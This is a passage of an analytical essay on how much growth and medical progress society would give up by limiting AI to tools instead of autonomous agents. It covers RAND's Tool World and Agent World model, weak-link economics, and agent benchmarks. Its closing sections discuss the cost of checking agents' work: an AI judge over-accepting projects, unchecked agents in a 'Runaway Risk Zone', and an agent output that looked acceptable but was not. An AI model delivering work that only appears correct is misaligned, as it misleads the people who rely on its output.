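The shares for medicine and mathematics are illustrative. The share for laboratory science follows from Anthropic's estimate that physical work takes about 40 percent of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science.

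The last two columns give a rough idea of what autonomy is worth. A tool can make thinking much faster but not instant, because the person directing it also needs time. This hardly matters in medicine, where instant thinking is only about 5 percent better than thinking ten times as fast, but in mathematics it is almost three times better.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) contains a more detailed model, based partly on 207,000 research sessions, with results given in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If everyone adopted today's AI, scientific output would be about twice as high in computing and statistics and 1.4 times as high in chemistry. If AI did every non-physical step, output would be 15 to 16 times as high in the most computational fields, but only three to four times as high in the laboratory sciences. The laboratory figure is higher than the 2.5 in the table, probably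 because Anthropic holds the research budget fixed, so money saved on analysis can pay for more experiments.

On these estimates, fully automating the thinking would produce about eight times as much output in computing as widespread use of today's AI, and two to three times as much in chemistry. A tools-only society would lose less than that, because tools will improve too. But even a factor of two is a large loss, and it doesn't fit well with Aguirre's claim that society would lose surprisingly little. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which would make the gains smaller, and it leaves out much of the effect of better hypotheses, which could make them larger.

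Better hypotheses may be the most valuable thing AI can offer medicine. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter. This gain is larger than the one the table shows for instant research, and it depends on accurate prediction. A narrow system like AlphaFold might make such predictions without any autonomy, if researchers can gather enough data to train it.

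### Laboratories that run themselves

Autonomous laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next one, could remove part of the physical bottleneck. In the laboratory row of the table, instant thinking makes research 2.5 times faster. If robots also halved the time for physical work, research would be five times faster. Autonomous thinking would then matter more too. If a robot finishes an experiment at midnight and a scientist has to read the result before the next one can start, the robot may sit idle for eight hours.

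These laboratories can't do very much at present. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated labs, told Hall that most of the experiments people can automate are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated labs can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software doesn't.

A ban on AGI need not rule out such laboratories. A machine that mixes battery materials, measures them and picks the next mixture is autonomous but narrow, like the bot that bids in auctions. Its makers could limit which chemicals it has and what it can do with them. A laboratory that could take on any question in biology, design its own experiments and order its own supplies would be much more useful, but also much closer to what Aguirre wants to prevent. Radar Digital reports that about 40 percent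 of the 528 scientists Anthropic interviewed expect AI to carry out entire research projects by itself by 2030, while 16 percent think it never will.

### How late would cures arrive?

Robots can't do much to speed up clinical trials, the slowest part of developing a medicine. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years. AI can help recruit patients, handle paperwork and spot side effects sooner, but tools that aren't autonomous can do most of that. To shorten the wait, researchers need an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts how patients will do later, and regulators have to trust it. AI may help find such signs, but researchers still have to follow patients for years to confirm that they work.

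The 12-year medicine example gives a rough idea of the delay that Aguirre concedes. Tools that double the speed of research would bring the total down to ten years, and instant research would bring it down to eight, so keeping people in charge would delay the drug by two years. If the drug would save 100,000 lives a year, that delay means 200,000 deaths.

Delays also add up when one discovery has to wait for another. If a cure for Alzheimer's disease depended on five such projects in a row, it would come ten years late. The delay would be shorter if tools improved research more than twofold. It would be longer if autonomous AI could also reduce the need for trials, for instance by simulating the human body well enough that regulators required fewer. The same uncertainty affects growth models that treat AI systems as researchers, because in those models each year's ideas build on the last.

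## How much growth would an economy limited to tools give up?

An economy limited to AI tools would probably give up little growth in the next few years, but it could give up a great deal over several decades. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the most direct attempt to measure the loss. In its model, an economy with autonomous agents is typically about 1.7 times as large by 2045 as one with only tools. That is far more than the "surprisingly little" Aguirre expects society to lose, but less than half the report's headline figure. The model probably overstates the loss in 2045, because it assumes that agents able to do any job were available in 2025 and that tools directly help only researchers.

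### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two versions. In Tool World, AI only assists people and never fully replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI agents work on their own, at least as productively as the average person, and firms can add as many as their computing power allows. He expects reality to fall somewhere between these extremes.

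Output in each world depends on capital, technology and labour:

Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

K is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, A is the level of technology, and ω (omega) is the number of people whose work one agent can do. The simulations use values of ω between 1 and 10. An ω of 10 means an agent works day and night at a little over twice a person's speed.

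Suppose agents do as much work as the whole human workforce. Labour then doubles while the number of machines stays the same, so output at first rises by only 57 percent (2^0.65 = 1.57). As firms invest in more machines, output eventually reaches twice its original level. This can't happen in Tool World, where the workforce grows only with the population, by 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year.

### Research in the two worlds

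The other source of growth is better technology, which comes from research. Human researchers make up 0.5 percent of the model's workforce in 2025, and their share grows slowly. More researchers produce more ideas, but each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. The report's equation is inconsistent with its text on whether existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. Either way, technological progress slows unless research effort keeps expanding.

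Tools multiply the output of human researchers by 1.1 to 1.9, while each agent does the work of 1 to 20 researchers. A country with a million researchers could therefore do the work of 1.9 million with the best tools, or of 101 million with ten million agents each doing the work of ten researchers.

### How many agents could there be?

The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy has and how much each agent needs:

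number of agents = χ × stock of computing power

Each year the economy invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in computing. The price of computing falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. χ (chi) is the number of agents that one petaflop-day of computing can support. A petaflop-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. At the start, χ is somewhere between one agent per 100 petaflop-days and one per 100,000. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as one estimate suggests, a year of full-time work takes nearly 90 petaflop-days. On that estimate, the most efficient agents initially need roughly as much computing as a brain, and the least efficient need about a thousand times as much.

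Sytsma also lets agents help create more agents, starting at a date between 2026 and 2030. He represents this by letting χ rise by at most 18 percent a year as computing gets cheaper.

Recent data suggest that this is too slow. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing power, which grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents that each unit of computing power can run rose by nearly 80 percent. Investment is also well above the bottom of the model's range, though below the middle. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

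*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. The supply of agents in Agent World is therefore plausible. But Agent World also requires agents that can do every job as well as an average worker, and today's agents cannot do that.

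### What the simulations found

Most of the values that describe AI are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The gap between the two worlds depends most on how many agents a unit of computing supports. It also depends heavily on the share of GDP invested in computing and the agents' productivity in research.

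Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents are inefficient and computing is scarce. In the model, tools boost only Tool World's researchers, so an Agent World with hardly any agents can do less research. A real economy that allowed agents would also keep its tools, so these runs are a weak argument for forgoing agents.

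The report also describes a threshold. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up 90 percent or more, its growth advantage by 2045 is much larger, but the report gives inconsistent figures for it in different places (more than 15, 25 or more, and more than 30 percentage points). Sytsma suggests that an economy that only partly adopts agents may get just a fraction of the benefits.

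The simulations don't quite establish that using agents only in research would be enough, because agents dominate research in the runs where they are cheap and plentiful, and there they also do a great deal of ordinary work. A government that let agents into laboratories but kept them out of offices and factories might therefore get much less growth than the threshold suggests. Having agents do 90 percent of research is also a smaller change than it sounds, because so few people do research. In an American workforce of about 170 million, the 0.5 percent who do research are 850,000 people, so fewer than eight million agents would be enough to reach 90 percent.

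### The average run and the typical run

The report's headline result is that Agent World's GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's. This is an average across all runs, and a few extreme runs raise it. For example, if Agent World's GDP were 1.7 times as large in nine runs out of ten and 20 times as large in the tenth, the average would be about 3.5. In some of the actual runs, Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's.

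Compounding the median growth rates gives a better idea of a typical run. An economy that grows by 4.6 percent a year for 20 years ends up about 1.7 times as large as one that grows by 2 percent. Growing at 2 percent, Tool World would need another 25 years to reach that size.

The average is the right figure for someone who thinks the extreme runs are about as likely in reality as in the simulations. But nobody has data on most of the values that produce a boom, so how often booms occur in the simulations depends mainly on where Sytsma set the limits of each range. One of these values determines how much harder or easier discovery becomes as agents take over research, and changing it by 0.01 can move the growth gap by about a percentage point. The median also depends on such choices, but is less sensitive to them.

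### Tools that help only researchers

Tools add just 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the model, largely because they raise output only through research. An assistant that lets customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more issues would have no direct effect on Tool World's output. The report cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 60 percent across various occupations and tasks, but it uses them only to set how much tools help researchers. The tools also never improve, so researchers get the same boost at the start of a run as they do 20 years later.

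If tools instead gradually made the average worker 30 percent more productive by 2045, they would add about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth once investment had caught up (1.3^(1/20) = 1.013). This is more than six times what tools add in the model. Tool World would then grow by about 3.3 percent a year.

The loss from forgoing agents would shrink by much less, because people in Agent World would have the better tools too. In a typical run, agents add about 65 percent to what people produce, if we ignore differences in technology. If people produced 1.3 units each instead of one, and agents still added 0.65, Agent World would be 1.5 times as large as Tool World (1.95 ÷ 1.3), down from 1.65 times. Better tools are good reason to expect healthy growth without AGI, but they only slightly weaken the case that agents would add a lot more.

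A 30 percent gain may also be too optimistic. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the idea of pro-worker AI, published a much lower estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks he expected AI to affect within ten years, a little under 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The result was a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

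The result depends heavily on how much work AI affects. If AI affected a third of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, productivity would rise by about 10 percent in a decade. Acemoglu's figure now looks low, since even the modest scenario in Korinek and colleagues' 2026 study has AI involved in 4 percent of tasks by 2030.

Sytsma notes that his estimate for tools is close to Acemoglu's, which he reports as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of growth a year. But Acemoglu's gain comes from doing existing work more cheaply, while Sytsma's comes from faster research. Tools could do both, so an estimate that included both gains would be higher than either.

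### Agents that can do every job

Agents in the model can replace people in any kind of work from the first year, and no simulation has AGI arriving in 2040 or never. This matters because a ban doesn't reduce growth until the technology it forbids is possible. If suitable agents became available in 2035 and growth rates then differed as they do in the median results, Agent World would be only about 1.3 times as large as the economy limited to tools by 2045.

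Agents that can do any kind of work must be able to repair roofs and look after patients, which requires robots. Sytsma treats these robots as part of the agents, and his equation limits the number of agents only by computing power. In practice, firms would also have to build a great many robots. He also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and the other costs of a rapid transition. In his later primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), he notes that electricity and the internet took time to have their full effect and that AI may too.

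The model also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want. This is reasonable when estimating what successful agents would be worth, but the expected value of trying to build them is lower if they might do serious damage.

Tool World is also stricter than the economy Aguirre proposes, which could include autonomous but narrow systems such as robot taxis. His economy would therefore give up less growth than Tool World. It might give up much less if narrow agents could do a large share of the work that general agents would do, but it would then also protect fewer jobs.

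### How large would the other benefits have to be?

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045, depending on how much a society dislikes risk.

He converts each run's output over the 20 years into a present value, discounting the future by 8 percent a year. He then calculates what percentage boost would make Tool World as attractive as Agent World. The boost is 23 percent, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP, for a planner who cares little about risk, but only 10 percent, worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP, for a highly risk-averse one. Risk aversion narrows the gap because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from rare booms, and a risk-averse planner cares less about making an already rich society richer.

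These amounts seem small next to an economy that is 3.6 times as large, mainly because most of the difference comes late. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth 21 cents in 2025. If the two economies grew steadily at their median rates, the gap in output through 2045 would be worth about three times GDP at that rate and about 5.5 times at 3 percent. Governments often use rates closer to 3 percent for long-term decisions.

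The calculation also stops in 2045, when the gap in output is widest. If the difference in growth persisted after that, the break-even value would rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP, according to a footnote in the report. The lower range is therefore best read as the cost of forgoing agents for 20 years and then reconsidering, which Aguirre would allow.

### The cost of waiting a year

Sytsma separately estimates the value of agents beginning to multiply a year earlier. The median estimate is about 60 percent of 2025 GDP at the same discount rate, or roughly 5 percent for each month. The estimates range from 20 percent at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th.

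The method exaggerates the value of an earlier start. It shifts the whole path of output one year earlier from the year agents begin to multiply, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. The same formula would give a value of nearly 20 percent of GDP for an economy without AI that grew by 1.8 percent a year. About a third of the median figure may therefore be ordinary growth.

Sytsma compares this with the lower break-even figure and concludes that a delay of about two years would cost as much as a highly risk-averse planner would lose by choosing Tool World. It would be strange if waiting two years for agents cost as much as doing without them for 20. He gets this result partly because he compares a median that ignores risk with a break-even figure that gives little weight to booms. A short delay probably costs much less than he suggests, at least in the first few years, when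 there are few agents and the two economies are still about the same size.

### Weak links

Even very capable agents might raise growth slowly if some necessary work stayed slow. Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such work a "weak link" because it limits output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts a precedent he draws from computing. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

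Jones and Tonetti calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a fraction *s* of GDP, then

GDP multiplies by (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A restaurant with free and instant bookkeeping still needs cooks, and no amount of extra bookkeeping will replace them, so σ is low. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

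| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

With their preferred value of σ, infinitely productive machines in every cognitive job would raise GDP by less than a fifth. This result depends heavily on σ, however, and economists have little direct evidence of its value for tasks that AI might take over.

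This is very different from Agent World, where agents can take over all the work and leave no weak links. The two are compatible if agents master office work long before robots can do most physical work. Growth would then rise modestly at first, and much faster once robots caught up. Jones (2026) argues similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

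### Keeping a few tasks for people

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, both with machines that can eventually do every task and with 3 percent of tasks always left to people. The second case resembles an economy that forgoes AGI, although in their model machines are unable to do those tasks rather than forbidden to.

If automation continues at its historical pace, keeping some essential tasks for people makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 either way, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks still need people. How much growth an economy gives up by forgoing AGI therefore depends mostly on how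 fast machines would otherwise improve.

Workers do very well in the economy where people keep some tasks. As machines make everything else abundant, the remaining human work becomes so valuable that labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 percent. In the models of full automation by Restrepo and by Korinek and Suh, labour's share falls towards zero. Growth in the economy with human tasks eventually slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks, but by then the economy is very rich.

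Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is less encouraging for anyone who wants AI only to assist people. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) after 1950 if they had kept improving their machines but never automated another task. The tasks still done by people would have limited the gains from better machines. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, but even their most cautious value of σ gives a loss of 57 percent.

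A rule that kept a person involved in every task could therefore give up a lot of growth. A ban on AGI would give up less if it still let narrow machines take over one task after another, as the spinning machine and the combine harvester did.

### What forecasters expect

Many economists expect AI to have only a small effect on growth. The economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect American GDP growth to stay near its historical trend until 2030, and put the chance of exceptionally rapid progress in AI at 14 percent. Even with such progress, the survey's forecast for growth in 2050 is 3.5 percent a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). That is lower than the typical growth rate in Agent World.

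Others expect far more growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks the disagreement is largely about how seriously to take weak links.

Electricity, engines and computers all transformed production without raising long-run growth above 2 percent, which supports the economists. But each left much work that only people could do, and AGI by definition would leave very little, so this history is a better guide to an economy of tools than to one with AGI.

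### Ordinary work matters more than research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of the gains from AI to come from it doing ordinary jobs. The usual view is that AI will drive growth by making discoveries that transform the rest of the economy.

By one estimate, research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Output per hour grew by around 1.9 percent a year, and research contributed about 0.4 points of that, half from private research and half from public. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment. Most of the rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

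Labour is also a much larger input than research. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more research raises it by just over 1 percent. Attributing all growth in total factor productivity to research, as some economists do, would still make the effect of research only half that of labour.

They also doubt that AI could replace researchers long before it replaces other workers. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long projects. An AI able to do all of that could probably do most other jobs too.

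One reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, accepts much of this but argues that AI research may be an exception. AI researchers are expensive, their work tolerates failed attempts and regulators mostly leave it alone, so companies have the motive and the freedom to automate it early. However, adding millions of artificial researchers may bring smaller gains than expected. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which Epoch AI summarises, argues that progress could depend on how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. In Sytsma's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which they produce ideas, except that in some runs agents get in each other's way as they take over research, and in others they make discovery easier.

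If Erdil and Barnett are right, most of AGI's contribution to GDP would come from doing the work of accountants, drivers, builders and shop assistants. Aguirre argues that physicists and biologists with good tools can make the discoveries society wants. Even if he is right, those discoveries would address only the smaller part of the economic loss from forgoing AGI. Aguirre also fears the loss of the more ordinary jobs, but society could not fully protect them and still get all the extra output from automating them.

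GDP is a poor measure of what research contributes, though. A medicine that gives retired people ten more healthy years may save many lives and hardly raise output. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. In the earlier example, a two-year delay to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year caused 200,000 deaths. American agencies use a value of roughly $10 million a life when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. At that value, the loss comes to $2 trillion, or about 7 percent of American GDP. Fewer than 20 such delays would match the lower of Sytsma's break-even figures, although few diseases kill enough people for one drug to save that many lives.

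## Why do firms want agents rather than tools?

A tool makes each task quicker but still takes up a person's time on every task. An agent needs a person only to give instructions, check the work and fix mistakes, so firms want agents wherever this takes less time than doing the work with a tool. By late 2026 that was true of some tasks, but even the best agents still failed at most complete freelance projects. Their success rate has risen quickly, however, so tools may soon lose their advantage on the remaining tasks.

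### A person in every room

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares giving a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that cleans by itself. However good the vacuum, somebody has to be in the room to use it, so cleaning a thousand rooms at once takes a thousand people, whereas a thousand robots could do it with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, which is partly why they consider full automation inevitable.

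The example explains why agents add so much more growth than tools in Sytsma's model, where the supply of people limits what tools can do. But it leaves out the people who check that the rooms are clean and help robots that get stuck. It is also an argument for autonomy rather than AGI, because a robot that can only clean rooms could pass Aguirre's test for a tool, just as a robot taxi could. Generality matters commercially if one system that can learn every job costs less than a separate machine for each.

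Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar argument about speed, using Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading program needs to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. That limit would cripple a firm whose rivals trade in fractions of a second. As AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing them grows. Branwen adds that a firm may accept an agent that is worse than a person in many respects because it is much faster or cheaper. Firms might therefore hand work over to agents well before agents can do it as well as people.

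In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider personal agents, which search, negotiate and buy on someone's behalf. People might use an agent because its time costs less than theirs or because it is better at the task. But the larger effect may be on tasks that people would otherwise not attempt. A homeowner who could save $40 by asking 20 plumbers for quotes probably won't spend two hours doing it. A tool that cuts this to one hour may not change that, but an agent that needs five minutes of attention might. The agent replaces no one in this case, because no one would have done the work.

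Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt personal agents first in markets where they already pay go-betweens, such as property and recruitment. In those markets, the agents would compete with workers. They also warn that agents can make a market worse even when each user has good reason to use one. Applying for jobs now takes so little effort that many firms report several times as many applications as in previous years.

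### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and it will improve faster if it can request them. Trial and error matters even more for learning physical skills. A recording of a robot arm moving at random would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording would have nothing to imitate. A system that controls the arm can try different movements and build on the ones that work best.

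AlphaGo, the Go program, learned in both ways. It reached professional level by studying human games, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool, so the option of acting can only help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is a mistake. While it is still learning, it can do damage that a tool cannot.

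The argument about learning is strong against a version of Tool AI that allows training only on fixed data. It is much weaker against Aguirre's version, which counts AlphaGo as a tool. AlphaGo chose its own moves in training, but it can only play Go. A company could likewise train a model by letting it attempt millions of proofs, then sell it as an assistant that only answers questions. The company would keep most of the extra intelligence but give up the speed and scale that come from letting the model act.

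### Does automation have to be flawless?

Acemoglu and colleagues give the main economic reason to think that tools can compete with agents. They argue that automation is useful only if it works almost perfectly almost all the time. Nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that made up values, or an investing agent that squandered a customer's savings. A collaborator can be much less reliable. Doctors diagnose better with a stethoscope than without one, even though it misses a great deal, because they supply the judgement themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect AI to be more effective at collaborating with experts than at replacing them in a large majority of cases.

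Companies have automated too early before. The Atlantic describes the "factory of the future" that General Motors (GM) opened in Michigan in 1984. Its robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and GM closed the plant in 1992.

Automation that works most of the time can also leave people badly prepared for when it fails. In June 2009 the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew were startled, overwhelmed by warnings and out of practice at flying by hand, and they stalled it. The Atlantic contrasts the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines have found that landings by pilots using the display result in fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landings.

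In these examples, people notice the mistakes too late, so "nearly flawless" is a reasonable standard for such work. But if a person can see at a glance that the result is wrong, an agent can fail quite often and still save time. How reliable an agent has to be depends on how much effort it takes to check its work and what happens when a mistake goes unnoticed.

### The arithmetic of supervision

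Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand and 30 minutes with a tool. An agent can do it unattended, after which the person spends five minutes reviewing the result. One time in ten the agent has failed and the person redoes the task by hand. The average human time per task is then

5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes

The person completes more than five tasks an hour with the agent, compared with two with the tool. But if the review takes 25 minutes instead of five, the average time per task rises to 31 minutes and the agent no longer saves time.

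| Review time | Agent fails 1% of the time | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.6 | 11 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 15.6 | 21 | 39 |
| 25 minutes | 25.6 | 31 | 49 |

An agent that fails four times in ten still saves a little time over the tool if each review takes five minutes, but if reviews take 25 minutes, even one that almost never fails saves less than five minutes. A firm with the agent in the original example would therefore gain little from greater reliability, but if its reviews took 25 minutes, it would gain a lot from work that was easier to check.

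Now suppose that a five-minute review catches only nine failures in ten, rather than all of them, so one task in a hundred goes out wrong. The average time per task falls slightly, to 10.4 minutes, because the person redoes fewer tasks. Over a hundred tasks, the agent saves about 33 hours compared with the tool. If the person with the tool makes no such mistakes, the agent is worth using only if the one bad result costs less than those 33 hours of work, or about $1,600 at $50 an hour. A clumsy product description costs much less than that, but a wrong dose of medicine may cost far more.

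The firm could also skip the review, which would save another 17 hours per hundred tasks but let nine more failures through. The firm would save money if each failure cost it less than about two hours of work. But a firm counts only the costs it bears, so it will check less than it should if customers or strangers suffer most of the damage. This is one reason Aguirre wants strict liability.

### How often do agents fail?

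Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures this on real freelance work. Its 240 projects come from professionals on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

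When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a sixfold improvement in less than a year, but the agent still fails about 84 percent of the time. In the example above, an agent with that failure rate would require about 56 minutes of human time per task even with a five-minute review, almost as much as doing the task without AI.

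Trying Fable 5 first would not have been cheap either. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. The average project cost $633, so if Fable 5 was equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, a client who always tried it first would have saved about $100 per project in freelancers' fees, before paying for the agent and for checking its work. The index understates how useful the agent is, though, because it measures agents only as replacements for freelancers. A freelancer who uses an agent as a tool may still save several hours with a draft that no client would accept.

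The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work. They count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

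However, Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that work. If other firms behave the same way, better models will have little visible effect on a task until they can do it well enough, and then people will hand it over quite suddenly.

Agents did better in ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. An agent that fails on 30 percent of days could still be worthwhile, but only if someone can review a whole day's work quickly.

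High scores on tests like these would not mean that agents can do whole jobs, because in most jobs part of the work is finding out what the task is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained.

The price of the AI matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis comments that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. For these tasks, a firm may prefer a cheaper model with more human help, even if the best agent would be more reliable.

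### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper as computing improves. Checking won't get cheaper at the same rate, because it depends on human time and experience. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that people cannot afford to verify. This divides work into four zones:

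| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The theory would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code sold first, since people can judge them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks are harder to check, but competition still pushes firms to automate them. Catalini and colleagues argue that it then becomes rational for each firm to use unchecked agents, while much of the risk falls on everyone else. The economy could appear to produce more and more while a growing share of its output only looked like what people wanted.

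They also expect good checkers to become scarcer as firms automate the junior jobs that train them, but the decline in hiring young workers is too recent to have caused a shortage of experienced ones.

A project from the Remote Labor Index shows how much work it can take to check an AI's output. The client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed mass without textures. The client would have had to open the model in the right software and inspect it to discover this.

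For now, AI can help improve work before a person sees it, but it is a poor substitute for the person who decides whether to accept it. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to have the same blind spots. The Center for AI Safety has some evidence of this false confidence from an AI judge it built for the index and calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25 percent, and it accepted more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's work as people did. AI reviewers were useful earlier in the process, where results improved when a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

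Catalini and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the cost of checking, which they model rather than measure. A proof checker can verify a long proof without anyone reading it, and automated tests catch many faults in software. A firm can also inspect a sample of an agent's work, as factories do with bolts. These methods work well if someone can specify a correct result in advance, or if mistakes are common enough to appear in a sample and minor enough to do no real harm. They don't help much with judging a legal strategy or catching rare, fatal mistakes.

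Better models could even make checking harder. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, thinks Fable 5.2 is often as good as a human expert. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, and are harder to describe. Reviewers will probably find them harder to spot too, in which case review time could rise while the failure rate falls.

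### Do people improve on the AI's work?

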